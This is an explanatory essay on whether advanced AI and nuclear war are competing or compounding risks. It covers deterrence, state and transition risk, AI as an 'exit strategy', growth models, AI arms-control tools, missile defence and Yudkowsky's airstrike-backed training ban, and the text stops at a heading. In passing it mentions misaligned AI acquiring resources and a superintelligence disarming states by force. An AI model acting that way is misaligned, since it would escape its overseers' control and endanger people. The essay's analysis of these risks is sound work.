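# Advanced AI and nuclear war: alternative dangers or compounding ones

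## The two dangers and the ways they can be related

Nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could each cause a global catastrophe. Governments have had large nuclear arsenals since the early Cold War, while the danger from AI comes mostly from systems that companies and governments are still trying to build. Researchers and officials disagree about how the two dangers affect each other, and in particular about whether reducing one requires accepting more of the other.

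Nine states hold nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, their chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, that these states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Around 4,012 were on missiles or with aircraft units, including between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert on ballistic missiles. Nearly all the warheads on high alert were Russian or American. China had about 620 warheads, most of them in storage away from their launchers.

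### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from an act by making it expect more harm than benefit from it. A state that hoped to win a nuclear war would first try to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they could be used, which is called a counterforce strike. To prevent retaliation, the strike would have to destroy every weapon, since a victim left with a few dozen could still destroy the attacker's largest cities. A state has a secure second strike when it can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one, however well the attack went. While both sides have that ability, striking first is suicidal.

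In a podcast interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former technology and security director at the White House, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that the size of an arsenal matters less than the part of it that would survive an attack. They said governments protect that part in several ways.

Silos are hardened underground launch tubes for long-range missiles. They cannot move, and an enemy can learn where they are. Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles between hiding places, under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. Russia and China use them, but the United States does not because, Winter-Levy says, the public would not have accepted nuclear missiles on the highways. Submarines are the hardest to find, and Britain relies on them alone. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's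 figure, so an attacker who missed even one would probably have failed. The United States combines silos, submarines and bombers, so an enemy would have to solve several unrelated problems within the same hour.

An attacker could take away a victim's second strike by destroying its weapons, cutting its leaders off from their forces, or building missile defences good enough to stop whatever the victim had left. AI might help with any of these, for instance by finding launchers in satellite images.

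Nuclear command and control, often written NC3, links leaders to weapons. It consists of the sensors, communications, procedures and people that detect an attack and authorise or forbid a launch. In the United States the sensors include ground radars, detectors of nuclear explosions and infrared satellites that look for the heat of a missile launch. Fixed and mobile command centres receive their data, and radio and satellite links carry orders to the forces. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the subject, some estimates count 250 separate systems, and the whole must work before, during and after an attack. Lalwani puts the number at more than 150, probably because the counts differ in what they treat as one system.

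Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if it detected that the national command had been destroyed.

A missile from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine closer to shore in perhaps half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on the command of nuclear forces. Within those minutes, officers must detect and assess the attack. According to the primer, the president then joins an emergency call with the defense secretary and the country's top military officers, who present the assessment and explain the options. Allowing for the mechanical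 steps of a launch, analysts estimate that the president has less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

The time pressure comes from the option to launch on warning, that is, to fire before incoming warheads land. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an account of US launch authority, cites experts who think that this option, combined with the president's sole power to order a launch, creates the greatest risk of miscalculation, for example after a false alarm. Defenders of the current system reply that enough US forces would survive an attack to retaliate, and that nothing obliges a president to launch on a warning. Their reply depends on this ability to retaliate. A government that began to doubt that its submarines or mobile launchers would survive would have a much stronger reason to fire early.

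### Two ways AI could be catastrophic

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and the military balance about as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. McAleese (2022) quotes similar definitions in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* The difference matters for nuclear risk because AI could upset the military balance well before any system is superintelligent.

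One danger is that AI systems escape human control. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals its makers did not intend. McAleese, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives several reasons to expect misalignment unless engineers take great care. High intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and a trivial goal is easier to program than a humane one. More resources help with almost any goal, so a very capable system could do enormous damage while acquiring them, even if it had no hostility towards people.

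The other danger is that states keep control of their AI and use it against each other. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an essay on superintelligence and national security, describes both dangers: a state that rushes to develop AI may lose control of it and endanger everyone, or it may keep control of a very powerful system. Rivals have reason to fear either outcome.

Nuclear deterrence affects whether a state that leads in AI could coerce its rivals. Winter-Levy argues that nuclear weapons make contests between states depend less on wealth and armies and more on willingness to run risks. By his figure, the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited power to coerce Moscow over anything the Russian leadership cares about deeply. He and Lalwani expect the same limit to apply to a state that leads in AI, as long as its rivals keep a secure second strike.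 If AI removed the second strike, the leading state could threaten and coerce its rivals with little fear of nuclear retaliation.

### Dangers that accumulate and dangers met once

Two dangers of the same size can call for opposite policies if one of them grows with time and the other does not. Bostrom popularized this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk adds up for as long as people stay in a vulnerable condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of a large asteroid, which is more likely to have struck the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because the Earth will have been exposed for a year longer. A transition risk is one that people face once, when they move from one condition to another. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses this term, while Bostrom calls it a step risk. Surgery carries this kind of risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom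 (2026) describes a patient with severe heart disease who runs a small risk of death every day without an operation and a much larger risk during surgery. If the operation succeeds, the patient can expect many more years of life.

Living with nuclear arsenals is a state risk, meaning that the total risk grows the longer the situation lasts. If the chance of nuclear war were an illustrative 1% a year, the chance of at least one war would be a little under 10% over ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and close to 40% over fifty. The first deployment of superintelligence looks more like a one-time risk, like that of an operation. The risk rises steeply around that event and then, McAleese argues, stops growing, because either the catastrophe has happened or an aligned superintelligence (one whose goals are those its makers intended) is there to prevent further ones.

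Both labels are simplifications. The yearly chance of nuclear war jumps in a crisis and falls afterwards, so any single figure is an average over very different years. Bostrom himself notes that superintelligence may arrive through a long series of advances and deployments rather than a single launch. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes one decisive disaster from an accumulative one, in which smaller social harms from AI build up until they pass a critical threshold. To the extent that this is right, AI is partly a state risk too, and one successful deployment would not end it.

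### Four possible relations

Two dangers are substitutes when an action that lowers one raises the other. The standard example is a one-year delay in deploying superintelligence. The delay gives researchers another year to work on alignment, which McAleese guesses might cut the risk from AI by about one percentage point. It also leaves the world exposed for another year to every danger that an aligned superintelligence could have removed, and he counts nuclear war among the risks that build up during a delay. One can calculate how large those other dangers must be for the delay to do more harm than good. But the trade-off assumes that an aligned superintelligence could end other risks. McAleese derives that power from the definition of an aligned superintelligence, which doesn't guarantee that nine nuclear-armed governments would let it do so.

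The two dangers compound if they rise together. Suppose Chinese leaders believed the United States was close to AI that could find their mobile launchers. Kristensen and Korda report that China stores the great majority of its warheads apart from its missiles. Its leaders could respond by mounting more warheads and preparing to launch on warning, which would make a fatal mistake more likely. In an extreme case, they might consider a preventive attack, made now because they expect the balance of power to worsen later. They would also have strong reasons to speed up their own AI programme and test its systems less. The AI race would then have raised both the nuclear danger and the danger of misaligned AI. McAleese also lists war among the things that could make AI more dangerous. The atomic bomb is a precedent, since governments developed it during a great-power war.

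The two dangers are independent with respect to a given event if it changes one and leaves the other unchanged. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. This ended both its limits and the official declarations from which outsiders learned what each side had deployed, but it made aligning an AI system neither harder nor easier. Similarly, a better method for detecting deception in an AI model would not remove any missiles. Such independence is seldom complete, because the governments that let the treaty lapse are among those that would have to negotiate about AI.

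Often the relation is mixed, meaning that it changes with the stage of AI development or with who leads. Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could help governments coordinate to avoid war. If so, its arrival would lower the nuclear danger, but the years before it could raise that danger, as one state pulled ahead and its rivals could not tell how far. Who leads matters because, for example, a system for finding road-mobile missiles threatens Russia and China if the United States has it, but they could not use it against the United States, which has no such missiles. Some of the technology also serves defence. Winter-Levy points out that Russia and China could use networks of underwater sensors to protect their own submarines, which mostly operate near home, and a better-protected submarine force makes a first strike less tempting.

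Which of these relations holds depends on the particular action and when it is taken, so no single one describes AI and nuclear war in general. A slowdown in AI development that the great powers agreed on and could verify might lower both dangers. If one power bombed another's computing centres, AI development would also slow, but nuclear war would become much more likely.

### Three questions in one phrase

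People who ask whether to worry about AI or nuclear war usually mean one of three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

It is unclear whether AI or nuclear war is the larger danger, partly because estimates of the risk from AI vary enormously. Bostrom reports that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, presents superintelligence as almost certain doom. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 10% this century, by which he means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. In a 2016 survey that McAleese summarises, the median expert gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome. There are no past cases to check these estimates against. The comparison also depends on the measure, because a nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity and still leave survivors who rebuild. Ranking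 the dangers by the risk of human extinction may therefore give a different result from ranking them by expected deaths in the next thirty years.

Ranking dangers separately can also mislead. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that ruling out great-power war would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century. He treats such a war chiefly as a risk factor, something that makes other catastrophes more likely, and counting only the people the bombs would kill leaves out that effect.

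*Superintelligence 27*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, reports his judgement that the state risks of waiting are low compared with the transition risk from AI. It also includes an objection by Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, so something may stop civilisations before they spread into space. A runaway AI would probably spread visibly through space itself, so the obstacle is more likely some other danger that comes earlier. This gives only weak grounds for fearing nuclear war in particular, because the obstacle may lie far in our past, such as at the origin of life. To be the obstacle, nuclear war would also have to destroy nearly every civilisation that reached our stage.

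Whether reducing one danger raises the other is a separate question from which danger is larger. Someone who thinks AI is ten times as dangerous as nuclear war can still favour a reliable hotline between capitals, because the hotline does not make AI less safe. Concluding that we must accept more nuclear risk because AI is the larger danger also requires showing that the particular measure against AI makes nuclear war more likely, and that no safer measure would achieve the same result.

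The best use of a donor's, researcher's or ministry's next hour or dollar depends on how much it would reduce each danger. In another invented example, one danger stands at 10%, and a million dollars would remove a thousandth of it, or 0.01 percentage points. Another stands at 1%, and the same money would remove a fiftieth of it, or 0.02 points, so the money does twice as much good against the smaller danger. Two causes can also compete for a budget when the dangers themselves are independent or even compounding, and it is then easy to mistake a shortage of money for a conflict between the aims. McAleese thinks that delay trades one risk against others, but still recommends starting with measures that help under almost any assumption, such as work on AI safety and governance and on reducing existential risks in general.

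Three views dominate the debate. Some writers think advanced AI is the way out of nuclear danger, because the risk of nuclear war otherwise accumulates and an aligned superintelligence could end it. Others think stopping dangerous AI is worth some risk of nuclear war, because they expect a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone and expect some people to survive even a very bad war. A third group thinks the race to build advanced AI makes nuclear war more likely, so restraint would lower both dangers and nobody has to choose between them.

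## The view that advanced AI is the way out of nuclear danger

Some writers think that the world cannot live safely with nuclear weapons forever and that advanced AI offers the best chance of escape. Arturo Macias makes the case most directly in a 2023 EA Forum essay, *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk*. He argues that a technical or political accident will eventually start a nuclear war unless the danger declines. In his view, political progress could reduce the danger but has proved too easy to reverse. He regards superhuman AI as the most promising way out because it could find solutions to human conflicts that people cannot, and he thinks anyone who wants to ban it should propose an alternative.

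Macias argues that the world without AI is so dangerous that "accelerationism is the only prudent strategy", though he does not claim that AI is safe. His argument therefore depends on how bad the nuclear danger is and how much of it AI could remove.

### How large and how lasting the danger is

Few people dispute that nuclear danger persists. Macias adds that nuclear weapons make other troubles worse, because a financial, ecological or political crisis can lead to a war that turns nuclear. A comment under *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* supports part of this. The commenter views nuclear weapons much as Ord views great-power war, and gives the examples of a breakdown in international cooperation and the release of biological weapons.

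The yearly risk is harder to establish. Macias, who was in his mid-forties, called nuclear war one of the most likely causes of death for someone his age in the northern hemisphere. A commenter on the essay reasoned that a 45-year-old has about a 0.5% chance of dying in a given year, so nuclear war would need a probability of at least 0.2% a year to be the largest single cause. The commenter found that figure believable because a group of forecasters had put the chance that the war in Ukraine would escalate to nuclear strikes on major NATO cities at around 0.5%.

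At a constant risk of 0.2% a year, nuclear war becomes almost certain eventually, but the probability passes one half only after about 350 years. That is a reason to find a way out within a few generations, and it leaves time to be careful. The risk also does not have to fall to zero at once. If it began at 1% a year and halved every decade, the chance that a nuclear war would ever happen would be about 18%. Slow political improvement could therefore be enough if it continued.

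Macias ends by recommending that humanity "recklessly gamble for resurrection". Economists use this phrase for a nearly bankrupt firm that makes wild bets because its owners have little left to lose. That reasoning works only if ruin is close and almost certain. A risk of 0.2% or even 0.5% a year is alarming, but a civilisation that faces it still has a lot to lose.

### Whether politics has failed

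Macias draws his evidence about politics from his own lifetime. In 1983 the KGB was searching for signs of a Western first strike, a Soviet warning system gave a false alarm, and Moscow feared that a NATO exercise was cover for a real attack. From 1991 until the mid-2010s, trade, collective leadership in China and closer ties between national elites seemed to make a great-power war less likely. Then Xi Jinping concentrated power in his own hands, Russia invaded Ukraine, and North Korea developed its arsenal.

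These events show that political progress can go backwards, though not all of it has. There are still less than a quarter as many warheads as in the mid-1980s. Macias does not rule out a political solution, but thinks nobody can count on one.

His pessimism about institutions also counts against his remedy. Governments and companies would have to build the AI, decide whether it was safe, and agree on its powers. If they are too error-prone to handle nuclear weapons, they are probably too error-prone to handle superintelligence as well. The commenter accepted that civilisation is badly equipped to handle nuclear weapons for very long, but thought the same was true of AI.

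### Whether AI could govern or mediate

Macias expects a superhuman system to predict the effects of policies better than people can. He thinks it would also have great political legitimacy because, not being human, it would have no nation or faction to favour. Countries that followed its advice would gain a decisive advantage, which would give others a reason to do the same.

A non-human system can still be partial, because some company or state will have chosen its goals. It can also be misaligned. Macias replied in the comments that developers train current AI systems to work with symbols, not to preserve themselves. But the usual argument for misalignment rests on the usefulness of resources and does not require such training.

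The decisive advantage might also lead a rival nuclear power to see an AI-guided United States as a threat long before seeing it as a model to copy. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes the argument that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. If so, it could not disarm other states against their will, and all nine nuclear-armed governments would have to agree to its proposals. If it could disarm them by force, they would have strong reasons to attack before it was ready. AI could therefore end nuclear danger peacefully only if governments trusted the system before it could compel them.

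### The silence of the sky

Macias also appeals to the Fermi paradox, the puzzling absence of any sign of alien civilisations. Like Kenzi Amodei in objecting to Bostrom, he takes this absence as evidence of a danger that comes before AI, but he also identifies that danger as nuclear war. He calls nuclear war an "alien killer" and AI only an "alien replacer" that would spread through space in its makers' place.

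The commenter questioned whether we would see the AIs at all, citing the economist Robin Hanson's model of fast-expanding civilisations. A civilisation that set out from a million light years away at 99% of the speed of light would reach us only about 10,000 years after the first light from its departure. That is very short on a cosmic scale, so most observers would see an empty sky until just before such a civilisation arrived.

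Macias weakened the argument in a later exchange by conceding that a first large nuclear war would not destroy humanity. He imagined people facing the same decision about AI again 2,000 years later. A civilisation that recovers so quickly can try many times in a million years, and for the argument to hold, nuclear war would have to stop it nearly every time.

### Whether a ban needs its own way out

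A ban on AI would leave the nuclear arsenals in place, so it is fair to ask its supporters what should happen next. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. The commenter on Macias's essay preferred new institutions, such as better voting methods and governments that rely partly on prediction markets, but admitted that these might come too late. Neither plan is obviously more reliable than aligned AI.

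A pause is easier to justify than a permanent ban, because its supporters can still plan to use AI to escape nuclear danger. They need only show that the extra time is worth the risk of waiting. The commenter would gladly accept another decade of nuclear risk in exchange for a decade of alignment research. At 0.5% a year, that is about a 5% chance of nuclear war, which the commenter also considered the smaller loss because it would probably leave survivors. Macias doesn't estimate how much safer a delay would make AI, so he cannot show that acceleration is the prudent choice.

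### The argument from economic growth

Economists have reached a similar conclusion from more general assumptions. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. He later developed the idea with the economist Philip Trammell.

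In the simplest model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), each level of technology has its own hazard rate, meaning the probability of catastrophe per year. The probability of surviving for ever is e^(−X), where X is the sum of the hazard over all future years. Suppose a dangerous stage has a hazard of 0.5% a year and lasts 40 years. It adds 0.2 to X, which means about an 18% chance of catastrophe during that stage. If faster progress shortens the stage to 20 years, it adds only 0.1, and the chance falls to about 10%.

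A second reason for speed is that people will give up more for safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and their lives become more valuable to them. The hazard may then rise and later fall as the economy grows. In one example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a hazard of 0.1% a year and a 65% chance of long-run survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

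This argument applies to nuclear weapons because they already exist and would remain if the world halted its research. In the discussion of the 2019 draft, Trammell guessed that most of the present existential hazard comes from things such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, and only a small part from current research. He suggested that if the hazard were 1% per century, stopping growth might lower it to 0.8%.

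The conclusion depends on several assumptions, the first of which is that the hazard eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any rate of growth, and growth alone does not guarantee that it will. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a world in which AI does nothing to reduce existential risks. In that world, faster growth raises the hazard.

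The second assumption is that protective measures speed up along with dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner construct a case in which protective measures improve on their own timetable while dangerous technology speeds up, and the acceleration reduces the chance of survival from a positive number to zero. Nuclear diplomacy could fit this pattern, since AI might help to locate missiles much sooner than governments could negotiate a treaty about it. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that rushing through a dangerous period fails if the peak of risk is high enough. In the simple model, the height doesn't affect the case for rushing, because civilisation has to cross the peak at some point. The objection works if people can use the time before the peak to lower it, as supporters of a pause hope to do.

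A third assumption of the simple model is that all the risk is state risk, but some of the risk from AI is transition risk. Doubling the speed of development halves the length of the dangerous stage, so the total risk stays the same if the yearly danger also doubles. If hurried developers skip so many tests that the yearly danger quadruples, the total risk doubles.

In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate which minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary in a business newsletter, takes this as a reason to accelerate. But a positive rate can still be lower than today's. In a passage that 2PM quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that faster growth increases the risk from new experiments if the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

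The most serious difficulty in applying the argument to nuclear war is its assumption that society chooses its safety policy as a single rational planner would. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted under the 2019 draft, objected that such a planner would spend nothing on nuclear war and keep no arsenals. Real states buy weapons because they fear one another, and greater wealth does not remove that fear. The 2024 paper acknowledges that policy failures could reverse its result if they were severe and lasting enough.

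Even if all the assumptions held, the argument would favour general technological progress. It would not show that superintelligence in particular should come sooner.

### What lesser AI systems could do

Some of the hoped-for benefits do not require superintelligence. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, lists tools that could address known causes of war, such as ignorance of a rival's strength and the inability to make believable promises. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI tools for existential security*, propose the early development of tools for forecasting, negotiation and treaty verification.

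**Inspecting arms agreements.** Governments are wary of foreign inspectors because someone who counts missiles also learns where they are. An AI inspector could be designed to report only what both sides had agreed to reveal. After both governments had examined the software, it could search a base and answer a single question, such as whether the number of warheads exceeded the limit. Such inspections could restore some of the information lost when New START ended, without exposing the forces. But the inspector would still have to see the missiles. If a rival hacked it, or hid a way into it beforehand, its records would give that rival a list of targets for a counterforce strike.

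**Brokering negotiations.** Each side could privately tell an automated negotiator what it valued and what it would accept. The system could then look for deals that diplomats had missed, including ways to divide an issue that had seemed indivisible. But a government's own negotiating software would also help it bluff. If each side's system predicted that the other would soon give way, both might hold out and lose an agreement that each preferred to war. A broker might also fail because Beijing did not believe a system built in California was neutral.

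**Enforcing commitments.** A state that is falling behind may want the leader to promise not to use a future weapon against it, but today no authority can make a nuclear power keep such a promise. Cotton-Barratt suggests that an AI that both sides understood could judge violations and control some means of enforcement, though he says we are a long way from trusting an AI that far. If the AI controlled only money held in escrow, it would be fairly safe but might not restrain a great power in a crisis. Giving it control of weapons could solve that problem, but then a false finding could start the war that the treaty was meant to prevent, and every party would want secret control of the AI.

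**Improving leaders' judgement.** With better forecasts, a leader could see that an attack would fail or that a rival's manoeuvres were probably an exercise. AI could also help citizens hold leaders to account, which matters when a leader would gain from a war that would harm others. Yet a leader who trusts a forecast too much may take risks that doubt would have prevented. In the LessWrong discussion of Cotton-Barratt's essay, one commenter argues that leaders usually have more money and better connections than the public, so they may use AI to steer opinion more effectively than citizens can use it to watch them. Using AI in early-warning systems raises further problems, because leaders may have only minutes to decide.

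### Missile defence

Macias hopes that cheap rockets will make missile shields practical. AI could help a shield track many objects at once, tell warheads from decoys and assign an interceptor to each warhead. A working defence could stop an accidental launch or a small attack and save millions of lives. A government that trusted its defence would also have less reason to launch on warning, because it could wait to see whether an alarm was real.

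The same shield weakens the rival's secure second strike. Suppose country B has 500 warheads it can deliver, and country A has a defence that stops 90% of them. If B attacks first, about 50 get through, enough to destroy A's main cities. If A attacks first and destroys 90% of B's force, B has 50 left, and only about five get through. A's leaders may still find five nuclear explosions unbearable, but the defence helps them far more if they attack first.

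B's leaders can do the same calculation. They would have the same reasons to expand their forces, launch on warning or attack early that Chinese leaders would have if they feared for their mobile launchers. They could also choose weapons that avoid the shield. They might do these things even if the shield worked badly, because B has to plan for the chance that it works well. A's government would feel little safer, because it has to plan for the shield to fail. A could end up facing a larger arsenal that B is quicker to launch, with almost no usable protection against it.

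Macias's essay contains evidence of both effects. He lists President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against Soviet missiles, among the events that accompanied the dangerous tension of the 1980s. He also lists a viable version of it as a way to reduce nuclear risk. The superpowers had already recognised the problem in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting such defences. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

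The effect of interceptors depends on what they protect. Interceptors around missile silos help a country's weapons survive a first strike, which strengthens its ability to retaliate, while those around cities reduce the damage a rival could do in retaliation. A limited defence against a few missiles would threaten Russia much less than a nationwide shield would, though China would have more reason to worry because its arsenal is smaller. Better AI could blur these distinctions if a software update made a limited system much more effective without visibly changing its launchers.

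### Whether the tools would come in time

Cotton-Barratt expects the danger to rise before AI tools for preventing war are strong and trusted enough to help. A good reason to expect this order is that a military can use an AI system for finding missiles as soon as its own officers trust it, but an AI treaty inspector is useful only once rival governments trust it too. Those governments may want years of testing, while new military systems arrive every few months.

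He proposes speeding up the protective uses of AI rather than AI as a whole. He guesses that the most promising are arms inspections, automated negotiation and tools for democratic accountability. He thinks a lasting slowdown in AI progress would also help, though he finds it hard to identify ways to bring one about. He is more doubtful about a temporary pause, because some states might continue in secret, or progress might become more explosive once the pause ended. A well-timed pause could still reduce the risk of war if governments used it to reach a common understanding of the strategic situation.

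## The view that stopping dangerous AI is worth some risk of nuclear war

Macias would accept danger from AI to escape nuclear war, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would accept some risk of nuclear war to stop dangerous AI. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for far too little, and he explained what he wanted instead in an essay for TIME.

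### The proposal

Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the computations that produce the most capable models, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear states would run some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

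Some readers took this as a call for nuclear attacks. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten to nuke countries that continued the research. Two days after the essay appeared, he explained that he meant conventional strikes, even on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country that threatened nuclear retaliation. He accepted the risk that the other country would use nuclear weapons first, but still supported the taboo against doing so. Vice was therefore wrong about the weapons, though its headline was more accurate, since Yudkowsky does rank extinction by AI as worse than nuclear war.

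He also argued that the allies should announce the policy in advance so that Russia would not misjudge them. Suppose the United States, Britain and China feared a Russian cluster so much that they would bomb it even if Russia was certain to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If Russian leaders expected the allies to back down, they would build the cluster and the allies would attack it, starting a war that the Russians had thought they could avoid. Yudkowsky conceded that attacking a country that had not signed the treaty would be extraordinary, because most treaties bind only their members. He did not expect governments to adopt the proposal.

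Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's president, renewed the demand in their 2025 book. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, they want an international authority to monitor every cluster larger than eight of the best chips of 2024, and they want to ban the publication of research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques. The threat of bombing data centres would back the treaties. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say the treaty's members should make every effort to make clear beforehand that they would use force, so that no government miscalculates. They think saving the human race would justify a limited attack on a country that defied the ban, and a full war if that country escalated.

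*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also in the supplement, sets the monitoring limit at the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and creates an agency to inspect larger clusters. Its process for settling disputes is meant to keep "Protective Actions" to a minimum. In a note, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the danger of a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. Their plan starts from a treaty, unlike Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rival powers deter one another by threatening sabotage.

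### What the argument assumes

The case for accepting some risk of nuclear war to stop dangerous AI rests on four claims: that an uncontrolled superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, that a nuclear war would leave survivors, that an unenforced AI ban would fail, and that governments would seldom have to carry out a threat to enforce the ban if the threat were believable.

Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the death of everyone on Earth was "the obvious thing that would happen" if someone built superhuman AI under anything like current conditions. His colleagues at MIRI give some of the reasons in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They point out that engineers do not write a modern AI's behaviour by hand. Training sets billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can adjust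 those numbers to give it a chosen goal. Developers have also failed at easier tasks, such as preventing users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers.

This is good evidence that nobody has solved alignment, but weaker evidence that nobody will solve it in time or that failure would kill everyone. Kraus (2025) regards the matter as open in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI could outperform people at every task. That is a large share, but most gave a lower figure.

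The claim that nuclear war would leave survivors matters because they could learn from the mistake, while a fatal mistake with superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it. It is uncertain how many people would survive a nuclear war, but the argument requires only that enough do for humanity to recover.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped advanced AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A fixed cap on computing power would also become less effective over time, because the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 100 times the permitted computation today would fit under the cap in a little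 over four years.

A ban must therefore cover every country that could build dangerous AI, and it must restrict research as well as chips. Enforcing it would not necessarily require bombing. Scher and colleagues would begin with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, which may be enough against a country that can't make its own advanced chips. These measures are least likely to work against the United States or China, which lead in AI development and have nuclear weapons.

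Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all believe their own survival depends on stopping superintelligence. Even a leader who disagreed, they argue, probably wouldn't want to test the coalition's threat. This is plausible for the leader of a small country. But if Russia or China stayed outside, the coalition would be weaker and its target could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

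### Comparing the expected losses

The trade-off can be written as a short formula. Start from a treaty with inspections, sanctions and chip controls, but no threat of bombing. Let *p* be the chance of an AI catastrophe under that treaty, *s* the share of that chance that the military threat would remove, and *q* the chance of nuclear war that the threat would add. If a nuclear war would be *r* times as bad as an AI catastrophe, the threat reduces the expected loss when

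*p* × *s* > *q* × *r*.

This leaves out the small chance that both catastrophes happen. The numbers in the table are invented to show how the formula works. In this example, an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people and a nuclear war would kill 4 billion, so *r* is 0.5.

| | High AI risk, effective threat | Low AI risk, weak threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe (*p*) | 90% | 5% |
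| Share of it removed by the threat (*s*) | 30% | 10% |
| Added chance of nuclear war (*q*) | 10% | 3% |
| Expected deaths avoided | 2.16 billion | 40 million |
| Expected deaths added | 400 million | 120 million |

The threat would prevent more deaths than it causes in the first case but not in the second. These results depend on how much of the AI risk the threat removes, as well as on the chance of AI catastrophe. If the threat in the first case removed only 1% of the risk, it would avoid 72 million expected deaths and add 400 million, so even someone who was 90% sure of catastrophe should reject it. If the threat in the second case removed 40% of the risk, it would avoid 160 million expected deaths, more than it would add, even with only a 5% chance of AI catastrophe.

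Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a global halt, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries refuse far smaller risks. This is a strong argument for a treaty, but it helps less in deciding whether to bomb a nuclear power, because reactor safety rules do not themselves risk killing billions. With *p* at 10%, *s* at 30% and the same death tolls, the threat would be worth making only if it raised the chance of nuclear war by less than 6 percentage points.

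Counting deaths also leaves out the people who would never be born. Someone who thinks extinction is 100 times as bad as a nuclear war, because it ends every future generation, would set *r* at 0.01. Even the second case in the table would then favour the threat. People discuss this valuation and *s* much less than the probability of doom, but much of the disagreement about Yudkowsky's proposal may come from them.

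The policy would reduce a transition risk by creating a state risk, one that accumulates over time. This added nuclear risk is easy to underestimate because the threat would have to stand for decades. Suppose that in any year there is a 3% chance that a nuclear state defies the ban, a 50% chance that the coalition then strikes, and a 20% chance that the strike leads to nuclear war. These invented figures give a 0.3% chance of nuclear war a year. Yudkowsky thinks making superintelligence safe could easily take 30 years, over which the risk would add up to about 9%. In their supplement, he and Soares suggest that 80 years might well be enough, which would bring it to about 21%.

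### Whether a nuclear state would give way

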